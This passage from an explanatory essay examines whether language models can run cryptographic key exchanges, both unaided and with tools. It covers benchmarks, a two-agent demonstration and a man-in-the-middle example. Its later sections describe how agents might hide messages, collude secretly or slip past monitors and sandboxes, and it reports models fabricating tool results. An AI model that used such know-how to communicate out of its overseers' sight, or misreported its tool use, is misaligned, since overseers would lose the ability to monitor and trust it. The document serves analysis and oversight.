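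Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar system for Gemini, but it may not preserve a secret. In the forum post *Thought signature not preserving information?* (2026), a developer describes asking Gemini 3 Flash to choose a favourite food in its hidden reasoning. The model chose tonkotsu ramen but gave different answers on the next turn, even though the developer had sent the encrypted reasoning back. This was one informal test, and the developer may have built the request incorrectly.

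Returned reasoning lets a model keep a secret from one message to the next without breaking the rule against outside memory, since the secret is still in the model's own text. But ordinary software encrypts that text with the provider's key, so this is not evidence that the model itself can encrypt anything.

### How well the encryption hides the key

Encryption stops the user from reading the reasoning directly, but the summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic offer can still reveal some of it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model finds the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, and the summary shows every division. A similar summary of a key exchange could include the private key. Anthropic's newest models and OpenAI's interface omit the summary unless the developer asks for it.

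Green found that when a model's hidden reasoning depended on a secret, the length of the reasoning and the response time could also reveal the secret. Square-and-multiply has this weakness because each 1 in the secret exponent's binary form adds a multiplication. A 256-bit secret with 100 ones takes 354 multiplications, and one with 150 takes 404. An exact count would reveal only about five bits of information about the secret on average, so this leak alone would not expose a good key.

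The providers' protection can also fail. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders could read encrypted reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including seven private keys in logs that users had made public. This was no longer possible after the researchers alerted the companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic now restrict where customers can reuse encrypted reasoning. OpenAI's system removes reasoning that comes from another organisation and, from GPT-6.2 onwards, also removes it if someone has edited the earlier conversation. Reasoning from several of Anthropic's newest models works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. These limits protect against outsiders but not against the provider, which has to decrypt the reasoning before the model can use it. For customers who don't allow OpenAI to store their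 data, the company decrypts the reasoning in memory, never writes it to disk and discards it after use. OpenAI could therefore read the key while the reasoning is decrypted, but would have no copy to read later.

The table also includes a model that writes no steps, although current models are far from doing full-size arithmetic that way.

| Where the key is | Can the model finish the exchange? | Secret from the user? | Secret from the other party? | Secret from the provider? |
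|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning | Yes, if the arithmetic is right | No | Only if they can't see the reasoning | No |
| Hidden reasoning, then discarded | No, unless the key is weak enough to recover | Yes, unless a summary shows it | Yes, unless someone passes on a summary | No, while the model is working |
| Hidden reasoning, returned encrypted | Yes, if the arithmetic is right | Yes, if no summary shows it and the encryption holds | Yes, on the same conditions | No |
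| Internal activations only | Not with a full-size key | Only if they can't run the model on the same text | Only if they can't run the model on the same text | No |

An unaided model therefore can't do this work undetected by someone who reads everything it writes. Its written steps contain the secret, so a provider that finds them can decrypt the messages as easily as Bob can. A provider that reads only the replies is in Eve's position, as is a user who sees no reasoning. They could still notice something odd, because the two parties would be exchanging long strings of random-looking digits. Encryption hides only what a message means, so hiding the existence of a secret message takes separate methods.

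## What changes when the model has tools

A model that can run code can leave the arithmetic to ordinary software. In Python, one line draws a 256-bit secret from the operating system's secure generator, and another computes the public value from the base g and the modulus p:

- `a = secrets.randbits(256)`
- `A = pow(g, a, p)`

With a 2,048-bit modulus, the second line replaces about 146 million single-digit multiplications and takes a few thousandths of a second. When Bob's public value arrives, the same function computes the shared number. The program can store the secret until then, so the model never has to write it down.

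These two lines are still not enough for real use. If an attacker replaces Bob's public value with 1, Alice raises 1 to her secret power and gets 1. `pow` reports no error, so she would encrypt her message with a key that anyone could guess. A well-tested cryptography library can reject such values, add the random padding that RSA needs and write keys in a format that other programs accept. The model then only has to call the right functions in the right order.

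### The AICrypto benchmark

In *AICrypto*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on three kinds of cryptography problem and let them run code on only one. They also collected scores from human experts.

| Part | Could the models run code? | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 multiple-choice questions | No | o3, 97.8% | 94.1% (best of three) |
| 150 challenges | Yes | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 56.0% | 81.2% |
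| 30 proofs | No | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.4% | 94.0% |

The researchers took the multiple-choice questions from university exams and online practice sets, then reworded them and changed the numbers so that models could not rely on memorised answers. Even the weakest model got 84.4% right. The human experts were three doctoral students, who had 12 hours, a textbook and a simple calculator. The models had no calculator because the questions needed little calculation.

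Some models still made mistakes in that small amount of arithmetic. One question used the textbook RSA key with modulus 187 and asked for the decryption of 44, which is 22. GPT-4.1 set out the method but calculated 44² mod 187 as 65 instead of 66, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the same square wrong. If a model carries the 65 through the remaining steps without another mistake, it arrives at 66 instead of 22. GPT-4.1 chose "None of the above". A model that can run Python can compute `pow(44, 23, 187)`, which returns 22.

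For the proofs, Wang and colleagues used unpublished problems from university courses. Two newer models graded the answers against a detailed marking scheme, and their scores had a correlation of 0.90 with those of human graders. Nine of the 17 models scored below 60%. Many of their proofs looked correct but had logical gaps.

The challenges came from hacking competitions in which players get a flawed encryption program and have to recover a hidden message. Each model worked as an agent, writing and running programs for up to 100 turns, and had three attempts at each challenge. The human figure is the success rate of the top ten participants in the original competitions, on the 100 challenges that had records. No model outside the top four solved more than 35% of the challenges.

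In one challenge that o3 solved, an RSA system fails even though every calculation is correct. A program encrypts the same message twice with the same 1,024-bit modulus, using the public exponents 71 and 101. Because 37 × 71 − 26 × 101 = 1, anyone can recover the message without the private key or the two primes. They raise the first ciphertext to the power 37 and divide by the second raised to the power 26. (In modular arithmetic, dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse.)

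Code execution handled the arithmetic in these challenges, so most of the failures must have other causes. Wang and colleagues found that models often tried familiar attacks without checking whether they applied. In one challenge, o3 confused arithmetic modulo p with arithmetic modulo p − 1. The same confusion would give a wrong result in the toy exchange, where the combined exponent is 6 × 15 = 90. The powers of 5 repeat every 22 steps, so a program can replace 90 with its remainder modulo 22, which is 2. This gives 5² and the correct shared number, 2. If the program uses the remainder modulo 23 instead, it still runs without an error but gets 5²¹ and a shared number of 14.

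### Newer models running code

The models tested in AICrypto date from 2024 and 2025, and later results on similar tests are much higher. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a competition in which cryptography was the category that suited agents best, and four agent teams solved every cryptography challenge. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges that includes 16 on cryptography. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 9.4%, but it refused 90.6% of the attempts, so it seems to have succeeded on all the attempts it did not refuse.

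*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test using real encryption schemes, most of them candidates in NIST competitions. An agent reads a scheme's source code and submits a program that attacks it, and the benchmark reruns the program with fresh random numbers. Researchers had already published practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. GLM-5.2 broke 32 of these, and Claude Mythos 5 broke 42. When models failed, they had usually found the right weakness but ran out of budget before they could turn it into working code. Two models also independently found an apparently new attack that recovers the full 128-bit key of a scheme called SpoC.

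*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) lists common attacks on RSA and on badly implemented AES as work that agents now do reliably. It lists advanced lattice problems and new algebraic derivations as work that still needs people, although Anthropic's attack on HAWK, a lattice scheme, suggests that agents are beginning to do some of this work too.

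Breaking a scheme is harder than using one, so these agents could surely run a key exchange. It is less clear whether they would run it securely, because running code gives much better feedback on whether an attack works than on whether a key exchange is secure. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) points out that an agent can run an attack and see at once whether it works, whereas models that only reason without running code miscount and skip steps. A key exchange, by contrast, finishes normally whether or not it is secure.

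### Two agents exchange keys in the open

A demonstration from March 2025 shows how easy a key exchange becomes with tools and what can still go wrong. Anton Pidkuiko gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents four functions for generating a key pair, deriving a shared secret, encrypting and decrypting. The repository *Tiny Cryptography MCP Server*, posted under the name antonpk1 and dated 2 March by Ecosyste.ms, contains the code and a full record of one agent's side of a conversation.

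The agent's instructions were to beware of a man in the middle, start with small talk and then find a way to send the word PAPERCLIP securely, but they did not specify a method.

1. The other agent suggested exchanging keys. The first agent generated a key pair and sent its public key as ordinary text.
2. The other agent sent its own public key in return.
3. The first agent passed that key and its own private key to the second function, which returned a shared secret.
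4. It encrypted PAPERCLIP, sent the result and decrypted a reply confirming that the word had arrived.

The model chose the functions, called them in the right order and copied keys of 32 and 64 characters without a mistake. Ordinary software generated the random numbers and did all the calculations, so the demonstration showed that the model could use tools but did not test whether it could do the calculations itself.

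The exchange also used a weaker elliptic curve than advertised. The repository's description specifies a 256-bit curve and a comment in the source code specifies 384 bits, but in the copy of antonpk1's code on the directory site Glama, the line below that comment selects a 192-bit curve. Such a curve gives about 96 bits of security, which makes it 65,536 times easier to break than NIST's 112-bit minimum. Neither agent mentioned the smaller size, although it could be worked out from the conversation, where the private key's 32 base64 characters encode only 24 bytes, or 192 bits.

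Models make similar mistakes when they write the code themselves. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) found that they reproduce common human errors, such as keys written directly into the program, weak randomness and unsuitable cipher modes. People make such errors often. The same paper cites a study in which 88% of 11,748 Android apps misused at least one cryptographic function. Models also call library functions that don't exist, but this is less dangerous because the Rust program won't compile, whereas a program with a fixed key compiles and runs normally.

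### Knowing who sent the key

The agent accepted the other public key without checking where it came from, despite the warning about a man in the middle. The toy exchange shows what an attacker could have done. Mallory, who can alter messages, picks the secret 3 and computes 5³, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 23. She intercepts Alice's 8 and Bob's 19 and sends each of them 10 instead.

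Working modulo 23, Alice raises 10 to the power 6 and gets 6, and Bob raises it to the power 15 and gets 5. Mallory can compute both keys, because 8³ leaves 6 and 19³ leaves 5. She decrypts each message from Alice with one key, reads it and encrypts it again for Bob with the other, so Alice and Bob notice nothing wrong.

Alice cannot tell from the number 10 who sent it, and more computing power would not change that. She needs something she trusted before the conversation, such as a public signing key that Bob's owner gave her or a certificate from an authority she already relies on. Bob can then sign his public value, and her software can check the signature almost instantly. Two agents that meet for the first time without anything like this can encrypt their conversation, but neither can be sure who it is talking to.

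### Getting the model to use the tool

A tool helps only if the model calls it. Wu and colleagues gave models a calculator and compared the problems on which it would have helped with those on which they used it. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS often didn't use it when it would have corrected a wrong answer, while Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 used it on almost every problem where it made no difference. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that models can call tools too often in one setting and too rarely in another, so a single correction would not fix the mismatch. For keys, calling tools too rarely is the greater danger, because coding agents sometimes make up a password even when a secure generator is available, and nothing in the output reveals it.

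Some models write as if they had used a tool when they hadn't. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), two of the 22 models, both small, made no successful tool calls on tasks that required them, yet several of their answers credited a tool by name and gave plausible values. A fault in the test software may have contributed for one of the two. A made-up public key would be particularly hard to spot, since a real one also looks like random characters.

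Tools can fail too. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) distinguishes failures that produce an error message from those that return empty, truncated or corrupted data with a normal success status. This difference accounted for almost all the variation in how the models behaved. A function that returned half a public key and reported success would fail in the second way.

A tester can check for these problems by looking at the record of tool calls as well as the final answer.

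1. Find the call that produced each key, and compare the tool's output with what the model sent, character by character. A key with no matching call came from the model.
2. Check the type and length of the key against the standard it is supposed to follow, and read any code that generates random numbers.
3. Make the tool return an empty or shortened key with a success status. A reliable model will report the problem and stop.
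4. Give the model the other party's genuine signing key in advance, then replace the public value in transit. The model should reject the replacement.

### Logging and restricting tool calls

Tool calls pass through software outside the model, which can record every request and result. In Pidkuiko's record, the key-generation function returned the private key to the model as text, although the description says that the function does not expose it. The request to encrypt contained the word PAPERCLIP. Anyone with the log could therefore read the message without breaking the encryption, even though the agent had announced that no human could intercept the conversation.

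Someone reading the log learns less when the model writes its own program, because the program can create and use a secret without printing it. The reader could still tell from the code that a key exchange had taken place. To recover the key, whoever runs the system would also need to save the program's files and memory.

Operators can also limit what a model's tools do. Wang and colleagues confined their agents to one folder and blocked 29 commands, including those for deleting files and gaining administrator rights. They did this to protect the test machine, and these limits would not have prevented a key exchange, which needs only Python. To prevent one, an operator could offer a few approved functions instead of general code execution, or control which other agents the model can contact.

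These controls matter because agents might be able to communicate in secret. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani et al., 2024) found that models had only limited ability to hide messages, although GPT-4 was markedly better than its predecessors. Experiments in 2026 suggest that code execution removes most of the technical barrier, leaving coordination between the agents as the main obstacle. *Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange* (Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2026) examines in theory whether two agents could hold a secret conversation alongside an ordinary one. None of this work shows a model doing public-key computation without tools.

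Tools make full-size cryptography practical for a model and give an overseer a place to watch for it. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green argues that a sandbox, a closed environment for running an agent, can force all traffic through a chosen exit, but that agents produce far more data than people could read. Other models would have to do most of the monitoring, and Green doubts that a cheaper, less capable model could reliably guard a stronger one.
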